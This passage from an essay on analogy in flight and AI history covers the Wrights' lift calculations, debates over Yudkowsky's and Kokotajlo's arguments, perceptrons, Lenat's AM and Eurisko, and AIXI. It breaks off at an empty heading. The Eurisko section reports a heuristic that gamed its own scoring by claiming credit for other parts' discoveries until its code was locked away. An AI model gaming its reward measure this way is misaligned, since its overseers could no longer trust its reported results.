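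For *k* the Wrights used 0.005, which engineers called Smeaton's coefficient, after the John Smeaton who designed the Wheal Busy engine. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, other people had derived the number from a paper of his. For *C* they used 0.545, Lilienthal's figure for an arched wing tilted at 3°. Their 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, and they planned to practise by flying it like a kite in a wind of 17 miles per hour:

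0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

The glider and its pilot weighed 240 pounds together, and the wind should have been just strong enough to hold them up, but it couldn't hold up even the glider alone, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur put the real lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount, or about 80 pounds. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that he afterwards predicted people would fly one day, but not within his lifetime.

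Flying the glider couldn't show whether *k* or *C* was wrong, because its lift depends on their product. The Wrights also distrusted their wind gauge. They had suspected that air was leaking through the cloth, but two small test surfaces, one of them air-proofed, lifted equally well.

In the autumn of 1901, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, a long box with a fan, to measure *C* on its own. Inside it, a balance compared the force on a small model wing with the force on a flat plate in the same stream of air. The ratio of the two forces gave *C* directly, because the wind speed and *k* affected both surfaces equally.

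Wilbur changed his mind quickly. On 6 October 1901, after some rougher tests on a moving bicycle, he wrote to Chanute that he was "absolutely certain" Lilienthal's table was badly wrong. He also noticed that other experimenters, including Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution, had measured values of *k* about two-thirds as large as Smeaton's, and adopted 0.0033. Ten days later he told Chanute that the first tunnel results put Lilienthal much nearer the truth than the brothers had thought, though he still considered Smeaton's 0.005 a mistake. NASA has since calculated a value of 0.00327, and notes that *k* isn't really constant, because it depends on air density and so falls with altitude.

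The printed version of Wilbur's lecture also corrects *C*. His own measurements suggested that 0.545 was nearly 50% too high. The table applies the two corrections in turn to the 1901 glider.

| Values used | *k* | *C* | Lift in a 17 mph wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wrights' plan | 0.005 | 0.545 | 243 pounds |
| Corrected *k* | 0.0033 | 0.545 | 160 pounds |
| Corrected *k* and *C* | 0.0033 | about 0.36 | about 107 pounds |
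| What they observed | – | – | about 80 pounds |

The calculation was too high by a factor of about 3. The constant accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and *C* for another 1.5. The remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from everything else, such as two stacked wings interfering with each other's lift.

NASA concludes that Lilienthal's table was right for the wings he tested but didn't apply to wings of a very different shape. Some air slips round the ends of a wing, and Wilbur found in a wind tunnel that fixing plates to the ends of a square surface nearly doubled its lift at small angles. NASA describes the Wrights' wings as long and thin, but this fits their 1902 glider better than the 1901 one, whose wings were 22 feet across and about 7 feet from front to back. Wings that stubby lose a good deal of lift at the tips.

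Copying Lilienthal had also made the Wrights' 1901 glider harder to control. They had arched its wings as deeply as those in his table, to one-twelfth of the distance from front to back. They had read that the point where lift acts moves forward as the wing's angle to the wind decreases. On their arched wings, it moved forward only until the wing reached a certain angle, then moved quickly backward, which pushed the nose down. They discovered this by flying one wing as a kite in winds of different strengths, and then reduced the arch.

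After this they relied on their own measurements. They tested nearly 50 model surfaces at angles from 0 to 45°, used the results to design a new glider, and made almost 1,000 glides in it in the autumn of 1902.

The Wright brothers also needed propellers. They had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, who turned out to have only rules of thumb after a century of ships' propellers. The brothers decided to treat a propeller blade as a wing that travels in a spiral, so that their tables of lift would apply to it. After months of argument, they designed a propeller by calculation. It turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed. The fact that the same tables worked for both wings and propellers is better evidence of a general principle than a glider's resemblance to a buzzard.

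### When a theory of lift arrived

The Wrights could look up how much a wing would lift, but they couldn't derive the number from the laws of motion. Newton had pictured a fluid as a stream of separate particles, and later writers concluded from this that the force on a tilted plate is proportional to the square of the sine of its angle. At 3°, their rule would give about 0.003 instead of Lilienthal's 0.545, and the 1901 glider would have lifted little more than a pound. Experimenters had discredited the rule in the eighteenth century, but anyone who had watched a bird glide already had reason to doubt it. Existing examples such as birds can therefore rule out a theory even when they are a poor guide to design.

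The modern theory owes something to Lilienthal's plates. He had found that an arched surface still lifts when its front edge points slightly downward, and Wilbur confirmed this in 1901. In 1902 the German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta, who wanted to explain Lilienthal's results, calculated the lift of an arched plate in an ideal fluid without friction. The Russian scientist Nikolai Zhukovsky published the general formula in 1906:

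lift per foot of wing = air density × speed × circulation

Circulation is roughly how much faster the air moves over the top of the wing than underneath, multiplied by the distance from the front edge to the back. The first part of the circulation theory of lift appeared at about the same time as the first powered flight, but it didn't cover real wings, which have tips. Designers had to wait about fifteen years for that, until Ludwig Prandtl extended the theory in 1918.

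### "Failure by Analogy"

In his 2008 essay "Failure by Analogy", Yudkowsky used the example of flight to object to people who say the machine they are building will have some ability because it resembles something else that has it. He compared this to an alchemist coating lead with lemon glaze because gold is also yellow. He thought some people's high hopes for neural networks rested on this kind of resemblance. The networks he had in mind shared little with a brain except a web of connected units, and he asked why nobody compared them to an earthworm's brain instead. He suggested that brains might owe their abilities to the long process of selection behind them, and consist of neurons only because evolution had nothing better available.

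Inventors built flapping machines because birds flap, and the machines didn't fly. Yudkowsky was fairly confident that the Wrights' final calculations never mentioned birds, and said their aeroplane would have flown just as well if no bird had ever existed. The lift equation supports him, since nothing in it refers to birds. But the idea of trying an arched wing didn't come from the equation, and the value of *C* that the Wrights began with came from a man who tested arched plates because birds have arched wings. Yudkowsky was right that an engineer can show an aeroplane will fly without mentioning a bird, but the history doesn't show that the Wrights would have found the design as soon without birds.

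Commenters on the essay made a similar reply, saying that analogies are a very good source of guesses as long as one tests the guesses. One argued that flapping was a sensible thing to try, since birds flap and it seems to help them. Yudkowsky had allowed that analogies work well in mathematics, where one can go back and prove what the analogy suggested, and the commenter thought people in other fields could do much the same.

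The Wrights tested wing warping on a kite, with cords running to the ground, before they trusted a pilot's life to it. Wilbur expected one of his wind tunnel instruments to produce a complete table of lift for a model wing in thirty minutes. A guess is much less useful when testing it is expensive, as it was for neural networks in 2008, when the only sure way to find out whether a vastly larger one would be intelligent was to build it.

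### Whether a complicated brain makes AI hard

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, used flight to argue that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that human-level AI is difficult to build. Kokotajlo was responding to people who expect it to take a long time because the brain has these properties.

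Kokotajlo asked readers to suppose that a simple neural network would be enough if it were ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. He argued that human brains would still look as they do now. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would not easily fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more time to eat the child. Because evolution acts on millions of individuals over many generations, it would produce intricate ways to get the same abilities from a small brain. He added that much of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability, and may instead keep people wanting the things that lead to offspring.

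Birds use less energy than aircraft and can take off from rough ground, and engineers still have no comprehensive theory of flapping flight. People built working aeroplanes without matching these abilities or having such a theory. In 1895, a sceptic's long list of things that birds could do and machines couldn't would have been almost useless for predicting when people would fly.

The argument is sound for complexity in general, since the brain's complexity, like the messiness Ngo pointed to, has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Kokotajlo accepted that a critic could still argue that AI needs some particular ability and that engineers won't achieve it soon, even with much larger networks. His example was learning from little data. An AI that learned more slowly than people might never get enough practice at running a company, because the world would change before it had finished learning. Kokotajlo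 called this a good argument, but he hadn't checked its premises and thought some were false.

Kokotajlo also offered flight as weak evidence that AI might arrive fairly soon. According to engine data collected by an assistant, people first flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per unit of weight. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he saw the data. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented. He thought that training a network as large as a brain for the length of a human lifetime might be a comparable milestone for AI.

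The evidence from 1901 is mixed. Chanute introduced Wilbur's lecture by saying that engineers who looked into flight soon saw engine weight as the great obstacle. He said the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. This supports Kokotajlo. Wilbur, however, thought that engines were already good enough and that lack of control held everyone back. Engines and control were both improving in those years, and the date of a single invention can't separate their effects, just as flying the glider couldn't separate *k* from *C*.

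The engine power needed for flight depended on the aircraft's wings and propellers, not on the power of bird muscle. Wilbur Wright calculated his glider's resistance from its angle of descent and estimated that a 100-pound, 6-horsepower engine would probably be enough. Wings with more resistance, or worse propellers, would have required more power. Nobody can make the equivalent calculation for intelligence, so forecasters use estimates of the brain's computing power instead. Kokotajlo wanted someone to survey other inventions that have a counterpart in nature, to see whether flight was typical.

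### The quarrel over the 2008 essay

Neural networks improved enormously after 2008, and people began to argue about whether their success had refuted "Failure by Analogy". *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, by the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023), provoked one round of the dispute. Pope cited "Failure by Analogy" as Yudkowsky's explanation of why he didn't expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks. In the same sentence, Pope corrected this to an explanation of why Yudkowsky didn't accept an analogy with the brain as a reason to expect it. Each side defends one of these readings.

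Yudkowsky's defenders say he claimed only that a machine can share one feature with the brain without sharing its intelligence. On this reading, the success of neural networks does not refute his claim. One defender pointed out that GPT-4's network would not have acquired broad abilities if engineers had trained it only to play chess, so being a neural network is not enough to produce them. Another essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 fits this reading. When someone praised neural networks for solving problems in ways that nobody understood, he answered that the lack of understanding was bad, but he did not deny that the networks solved the problems.

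Yudkowsky's critics read his essays as a forecast. In one essay, he listed several plans for building AI, including running the most advanced neural networks on powerful computers, and described them all as ways to believe that one can build AI without understanding intelligence. He also wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine knowing only that birds somehow fly, and that one needs the concept of lift. Engineers then built very capable networks without any comparable theory. One critic mentioned the Montgolfier brothers, who built balloons that flew even though they wrongly believed that smoke, rather than heat, made the balloons rise.

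"Failure by Analogy" doesn't say that neural networks can't work, so the defenders are right about its logic. The critics have a good case about the essays as a whole, because a reader in 2008 would have come away expecting little from networks that nobody understood. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, so nobody can score his predictions exactly. The Wrights' case is also awkward for his remark about lift, because they knew a wing pushes air downward and had excellent measurements, but flew without a theory that could predict those measurements.

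Pope also makes the more ambitious claim that brains and the best AI systems have converged. He says both learn mostly by predicting their input and relatively little from reward. He adds that the researchers who built these systems were mostly looking for whatever worked on language, not trying to imitate the brain. If he is right, this similarity is much better evidence than the fact that both are webs of connected units, because it concerns how they learn. The two are not fully independent, though, because neural networks draw partly on neuroscience.

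One participant in the dispute thought the brain had given people good reason to be optimistic about neural networks. Neural networks did succeed, but the inventors of flapping machines had reasoned from birds in much the same way and failed. Anyone who judges this kind of reasoning by neural networks alone will overrate it.

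## Three early AI systems and the lessons drawn from them

People who built early AI programs often knew that a program worked without knowing why, but they drew general lessons from it anyway. Many researchers took the limits of the perceptron, a simple neural network from the 1950s, as limits on neural networks in general, which was too pessimistic. AM, a program from 1976, led to too much optimism. Its mathematical discoveries seemed to show that a computer could make discoveries in almost any field if it had enough heuristics, rules that often work but can be wrong. AM's successor, Eurisko, won two national war-game tournaments, but the man who wrote both programs came to think that AM's success had been something of a fluke.

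### How a perceptron learns

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published the perceptron in 1958 as a model of how a brain might store information. In its simplest form it is a single unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. With two inputs, each either 0 or 1, the unit works like this:

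output = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* > 0, and otherwise 0

Rosenblatt's learning rule changes the weights and bias only after a mistake. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to the bias. If the unit outputs 1 when it should output 0, the rule subtracts the same amounts.

Suppose the unit has to learn "or", outputting 1 when at least one input is 1, and its weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and bias *b* all start at 0. It wrongly outputs 0 for the inputs 0 and 1, so the rule raises *w*₂ and *b* to 1. The unit then wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 0, so the rule lowers *b* back to 0. After two more similar corrections, both weights are 1, the bias is 0, and the unit gets all four cases right.

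By 1962 Rosenblatt and others had proved that if any set of weights classifies every example correctly, this rule will find one after a finite number of mistakes. In 1958 the *New York Times* had already reported that the US Navy, which was paying for the research, expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

But no weights work for some simple tasks. One is "exclusive-or", which means outputting 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Each of the four possible pairs of inputs puts a condition on the weights, and the four conditions can't all be met.

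| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Correct output | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *b* ≤ 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *b* > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 |

Adding the two conditions for an output of 1 gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and adding the two for an output of 0 gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. No numbers can satisfy both, so Rosenblatt's rule would never stop making corrections.

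### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed a more powerful machine in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Its input is a picture of black and white dots. Many fixed detectors each take some of the dots as input and output 0 or 1, and a single trainable unit combines their outputs. The machine can easily compute exclusive-or if the designer includes a detector that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The trainable unit can then use a weight of 1 for each input and −2 for the detector, with a bias of −0.5.

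So Minsky and Papert asked how many dots of the picture a single detector must take input from. One of their tasks was to tell whether the number of black dots is odd. Exclusive-or is the two-dot case. They proved that at least one detector must take input from every dot. Another task was to tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Here the number of dots that some detector must take input from grows without limit as the picture gets larger. If every detector takes input from only a few dots, no amount of training will enable the system to do either task on large pictures.

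These theorems are still true, but they apply only to machines with one trainable layer. Minsky and Papert had no such theorem about networks with more layers. They reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Researchers already knew that deeper networks could compute more, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of similar units can compute any logical function. But researchers had no good way to train deeper networks.

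Many readers nevertheless took the book as a judgment against neural networks in general, and money and students went to research on programs that manipulate symbols. The book probably wasn't the only cause. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who later interviewed many of the people involved, concluded that the field was already struggling because nobody could train the deeper networks.

### Training the hidden layers

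A network with one extra layer can compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) computes "or", another computes "and", and the output unit outputs 1 when the "or" unit is on and the "and" unit is off. Rosenblatt's rule can't produce this arrangement, because it requires the correct output of every unit it trains, and the examples give the correct output only for the whole network. A slight change to a weight also usually has no effect on a unit that can only output 0 or 1, so the result doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction.

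Backpropagation solves both problems. It uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a small change in any weight changes the network's output slightly. After each example, the procedure compares the network's output with the correct one and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Paul Werbos described the idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, and networks they trained this way learned exclusive-or.

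Much deeper networks could learn only after further changes. Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018), mentions thirty years of growth in computer power, a different response curve for the units, and a way of training networks in stages.

Minsky and Papert had pointed out that the perceptron's learning theorem had no counterpart for deeper networks, and backpropagation didn't supply one. Backpropagation can get stuck at weights that no small change will improve, even though much better weights exist. This mattered much less in practice than one might have feared, and large networks trained by backpropagation later worked better than almost anyone had expected. It was reasonable to want a guarantee that training would find good weights, but the lack of one was weak evidence that the networks would fail.

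Backpropagation also lets a network learn detectors that its designer would otherwise have to supply. When a perceptron computes exclusive-or using an "and" detector it was given, it succeeds mainly because the designer knew which detector it needed. With AM, it took several years to work out how much the designer had supplied.

### How AM got from lists to numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM for his doctorate at Stanford. It started with about a hundred sketchy concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 heuristics for inventing and judging new concepts. It chose what to do next from a list of small tasks ranked by how promising they looked. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. AM also conjectured that every whole number above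 1 is a product of primes in only one way, though it could not prove theorems.

AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program that tested whether something was an example of it. These programs were in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy had based partly on mathematical logic. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how AM tried to generalise the concept "set of sets". The existing program checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM replaced the word "set" with "list", which produced a program that checked for a list of lists. AM treated the new program as the definition of a worthwhile concept, and could then look for examples and patterns.

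AM arrived at the concept of number by a similar accident. To test whether two lists were equal, a program checked that their first items were equal, then did the same with the rest of each list. AM deleted the check on the first items. Given the lists (*a*, *b*, *c*) and (*x*, *y*, *z*), the original program returns "no" as soon as it compares *a* with *x*. The shortened program removes one item from each list at a time, finds that both run out together, and returns "yes". It tests whether two lists have the same length, and so whether two collections have the same number of things.

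Once AM had numbers, it went on to multiplication and divisors. One of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases, which led it to numbers with very few divisors, the primes. It even found an odd use for primes, approximating any angle up to 180° to within 1° by adding two angles that are each a prime number of degrees (if 0 and 1 also count). But Lenat thought most of AM's other concepts were either already well known or worthless. One worthless operation tested whether two things were equal and then added the answer, true or false, to a third thing as a new member.

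### Why the method failed on heuristics

AM found good concepts less often the longer it ran. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, and random changes to code that long rarely produce anything useful. Lenat thought at first that AM needed new heuristics for the new areas of mathematics it was reaching. AM's heuristics had been good at improving concepts, so in 1976 he began trying to use them to improve one another. He reported that "time after time, the results were terrible".

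Lenat eventually decided that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs, not mathematics. Because of where Lisp came from, many ideas in elementary mathematics happen to be short Lisp programs, so a small change to one often gives another. Heuristics have no such connection with Lisp. Some took more than a page of code, and a small change usually broke them. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, it looks "much more like a fluke that AM worked". He also attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because he had given it the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item twice, which is a natural way to represent the numbers one adds or multiplies. He and John Seely Brown took up the problem in a 1984 paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

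Lenat tested his diagnosis by changing how he wrote the heuristics down. He replaced each rule's two long pieces of code, one for when to apply it and one for what to do, with dozens of short entries that each had a known purpose. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old ways of altering code began to produce useful heuristics again. This is fairly good evidence that the representation had been the problem, which also means that much of the improvement came from Lenat. He had spent six years finding a suitable vocabulary, although the new program, Eurisko, added some of the later entries itself.

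### Eurisko's fleets

Lenat tried Eurisko on eight kinds of task, and it became famous for one of them, a war game called Traveller. Players could spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. The journalist George Johnson reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that a player had to consider some fifty factors to design a single ship.

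Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and searched for rules that explained why one version beat another. It ran for about 1,300 hours. Every 12 hours or so of running time, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong, and rewarded ones he liked.

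Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Most of the other players at the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's. After three more exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

Eurisko based another ship in the final fleet on a lifeboat that had been the only survivor of a losing fleet because it was too small and quick to hit. In the last round, Lenat explained to his opponent that if his own fleet were losing, he could leave this ship in front while the rest withdrew for repairs, and then start the battle again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

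The organisers changed the rules for 1982, partly to stop this, but Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armour. Lenat retired it after the organisers said they would abolish the competition if it won a third time.

Lenat called some of Eurisko's discoveries loopholes, and said they probably had little application to real navies. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough.

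Eurisko also found loopholes in its own scoring. Each heuristic had a score called its Worth, and one new heuristic quickly reached 999 out of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited until they saw that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. They had to put part of the code where Eurisko couldn't change it.

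### Critics of AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used Lenat's program as an example of a wider fault in AI research. People built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory they contained, which left other researchers with nothing firm to build on. In the paper's introduction, which Derek Partridge (1990) reprinted, they warned that a written theory may not match the program in detail, and that the program's performance then makes the theory look well supported, so that nobody examines it in any other way.

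Lenat accepted many of his critics' detailed points. His thesis had listed 243 heuristics, but the program contained about 150, some of them very large. He insisted that he had described AM's overall control correctly, but agreed that some of the parts they found obscure, which wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs, were central to how it worked. So readers of the thesis could easily have credited the heuristics with results that were partly due to Lisp.

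Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. This is a little unfair to Lenat, who had tried to explain them. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, thought Lenat's attempt was unusual because researchers in the field mostly abandoned their programs after a few good demonstrations. But Haase also observed that AM had seemed likely to lead to automated super-mathematicians, and none had appeared.

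Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, had described a related problem in his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Programmers like to name parts of a program after mental abilities. Someone who calls the main procedure UNDERSTAND may soon believe that it understands, and readers may believe it too. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it did some part of understanding.

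Eurisko would have benefited from having its suggestive names replaced with meaningless ones. In a March 1981 log from Lenat's files (Lenat, 1981), the program printed that it was "AlmostCertain" that looking for examples of perfect squares would be worthwhile. "AlmostCertain" stands for the number 825. A heuristic's score of 999 might have caused less excitement if Lenat had called the score G0035 instead of Worth.

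### Programs as evidence for a law of intelligence

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made a much more ambitious claim about early programs in a lecture published in 1976. Their hypothesis was that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system, as they defined it, is a machine that stores patterns that can stand for things, combines them into larger structures, and has procedures for making, copying and changing these structures. An ordinary computer can be one, and they thought the human mind was another.

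They regarded this as an empirical law, comparable to the biological theory that all living things consist of cells. Each new program was an experiment. Programs that solved problems were evidence that symbols are sufficient for intelligence. Psychological studies of people solving problems, and the lack of any rival explanation, were evidence that symbols are necessary.

A program may succeed for reasons other than the law it is supposed to support. In his essay, McDermott used Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver as an example of a misleading name. He thought people would have expected less of it if it had been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

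Early researchers also chose problems that suited their machines. Brooks describes the "blocks world", in which programs reasoned about stacks of toy blocks. Researchers typed in where the blocks or their edges were, so the programs didn't have to see anything. They thought this was justified because a 1963 thesis by Larry Roberts had shown that a computer could find the edges of blocks in a carefully lit scene. Brooks points out that nobody was interested in blocks for their own sake, and that the blocks world was a sensible way to make progress with the tools available. But programs that all received neat descriptions of their problems aren't independent pieces of evidence that manipulating symbols is enough for intelligence, however many of them there are.

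Neural networks have since made it harder to believe that intelligence requires symbols, because nobody gives them explicit symbols to reason with. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the networks run on digital computers, which are symbol systems. But by that standard any program would support the hypothesis, and we would learn very little about intelligence from it.

### How much the designer supplied

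The history of AM shows why it matters how much a designer contributed to a program's success. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that AM had a 90% chance of rediscovering arithmetic if its method was general, and an 80% chance if the method worked only because Lisp suits mathematics. The discovery then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Now suppose the same method had a 70% chance of improving heuristics if it was general and a 10% chance if it wasn't. It failed, which gives a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one-third. The failure on heuristics was much stronger evidence than the success in mathematics, because Lenat had unknowingly made the mathematics easier for AM but not the work on heuristics.

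Eurisko does better by this standard in Traveller, because nobody knew the winning design in advance and so nobody could have given it to the program. Lenat supplied the concepts, the starting fleet and a lot of supervision, and he credited the first victory about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. But he had never played the game or seen anyone play it, and the game's designers had analysed it by computer and concluded that about twenty huge ships were best.

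Eurisko also applied some general strategies, such as the feint and the trap, to the board game Go. Lenat had taken these strategies from chess and bridge and didn't know the rules of Go when he wrote them down, so he can't have built any knowledge of Go into them. Eurisko never played Go very well.

In the fleet game, Eurisko could also test every idea in an exact simulation of the rules. Lenat thought a discovery program needs a way to run experiments, but he saw that a simulation limits what the program can discover. For example, a program that experiments in a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but will never discover Einstein's.

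The best way to measure the designer's contribution is to remove part of it and run the program again. Lenat did something like this with simulated animals, which hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears. He doesn't seem to have done the equivalent for AM, and for decades nobody else could, because he said he had kept no copy of either program.

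This changed after Lenat died in 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes searching that November for file names printed in Lenat's thesis and finding the files in a public archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password until his death. Another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version of the program that runs on a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat used. White_Flame reports that it needed almost no changes.

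The recovered code shows that Eurisko was a real, working program, which some people had doubted because so few had seen it run. The recovered version may not be the one that won the tournaments. Someone who later worked for Lenat recalled that Lenat had spent about three years developing one continuously saved copy on a machine at Xerox, and thought that copy was almost certainly lost. Running the program also doesn't show where its discoveries came from. To test this for AM, someone could now rewrite the starting concepts in a language that suits mathematics less well, leave the heuristics unchanged, and count how many useful concepts still appear.

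## A mathematical theory of intelligence built without examples

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 without using brains or AI programs as examples, whereas Carnot had working engines to study and the Wrights had birds. AIXI is an ideal agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to collect as much reward as possible. Hutter derived its behaviour from probability theory and the principle that simple explanations deserve more belief than complicated ones. If a theory like this were complete, nobody would need brains or neural networks as evidence about intelligence. But it leaves some important questions open, and studying existing examples might answer them.

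### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI predicts by a method that Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, published in 1964. Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s arrives one symbol at a time. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computer program that could be producing it. All the programs run on one general-purpose computer, the reference machine, and each program is a string of bits. A program of length *l* gets a weight of 2^−*l*, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for every bit. This weighting is an exact version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

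The predictor discards any program whose output disagrees with the sequence so far. The remaining programs vote on the next symbol in proportion to their weights. If *M*(*x*) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the sequence *x*, then

probability that *a* comes next = *M*(*xa*) ÷ *M*(*x*)

In a simplified example, only two programs fit the data so far, one of 5 bits and one of 9 (in reality, infinitely many would fit). Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, a ratio of 16 to 1. The 5-bit program outputs 0 next and the 9-bit program outputs 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. If a 1 arrives, the 5-bit program drops out and the 9-bit program has all the weight from then on.

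This method learns quickly. Suppose the true program is *N* bits long, and the predictor always bets on the symbol with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight drops out. The total starts at no more than 1, so after *k* mistakes at most 2^−*k* is left. The true program never drops out, and its weight is 2^−*N*, so the predictor can't make more than *N* mistakes, however long the sequence is. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) points out that this would hold even for a program that generates films. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sources that involve chance.

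### From predictions to actions

AIXI uses the same weights to decide what to do. In each round it takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI keeps every program that would have returned the same observations and rewards so far, given its past actions. For each possible next action, it calculates the total reward it can expect from then on, assuming it will keep choosing as well as possible. It then takes the action with the highest total.

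AIXI sometimes acts against its best guess about its environment. Suppose the 5-bit and 9-bit programs are rival descriptions of an environment, and the agent can take action A or action B once. A earns 0.05 only if the shorter program is right, and B earns 1 only if the longer one is right (the rewards are invented). The expected reward is 16/17 × 0.05, or about 0.047, for A and 1/17, or about 0.059, for B. AIXI chooses B because its expected reward is higher, even though B has a 16/17 chance of earning nothing.

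### A score for any agent

Hutter and his student Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, based a measure of intelligence on this theory. In *Universal Intelligence*, they defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula adds up an agent's performance over every environment in a very large set:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*

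| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π |
| μ | An environment, including the rewards it gives |
| *E* | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *K*(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on the reference machine |
| *V*(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect to collect in μ |

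Suppose a program that describes chess needs at least 1,000 bits (an invented figure). Perfect play then adds at most 2^−1000 to an agent's score. Getting half of the available reward in a 10-bit environment adds 2^−11. Deep Blue therefore scores very low. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

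Planning ahead also raises the score. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that looks only one turn ahead will keep resting.

AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They derived that measure from AIXI's equations, so the score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

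Legg and Hutter were less sure how well people would score, because human brains are specialised for handling information from human senses. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, argues that people would probably score very low, because they would be hopeless at predicting a complicated program picked at random. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict such a program. The formula also gives complicated environments very little weight, so a person's score would depend mostly on simple ones, where Legg and Hutter expect people to do well.

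The theory does rely on some examples. Legg and Hutter based their informal definition on ten definitions that psychologists had written for human intelligence. They also supported Occam's razor with an example from intelligence tests. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth. So human judgment helped decide what counts as an intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the definition's wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

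### What the theory leaves open

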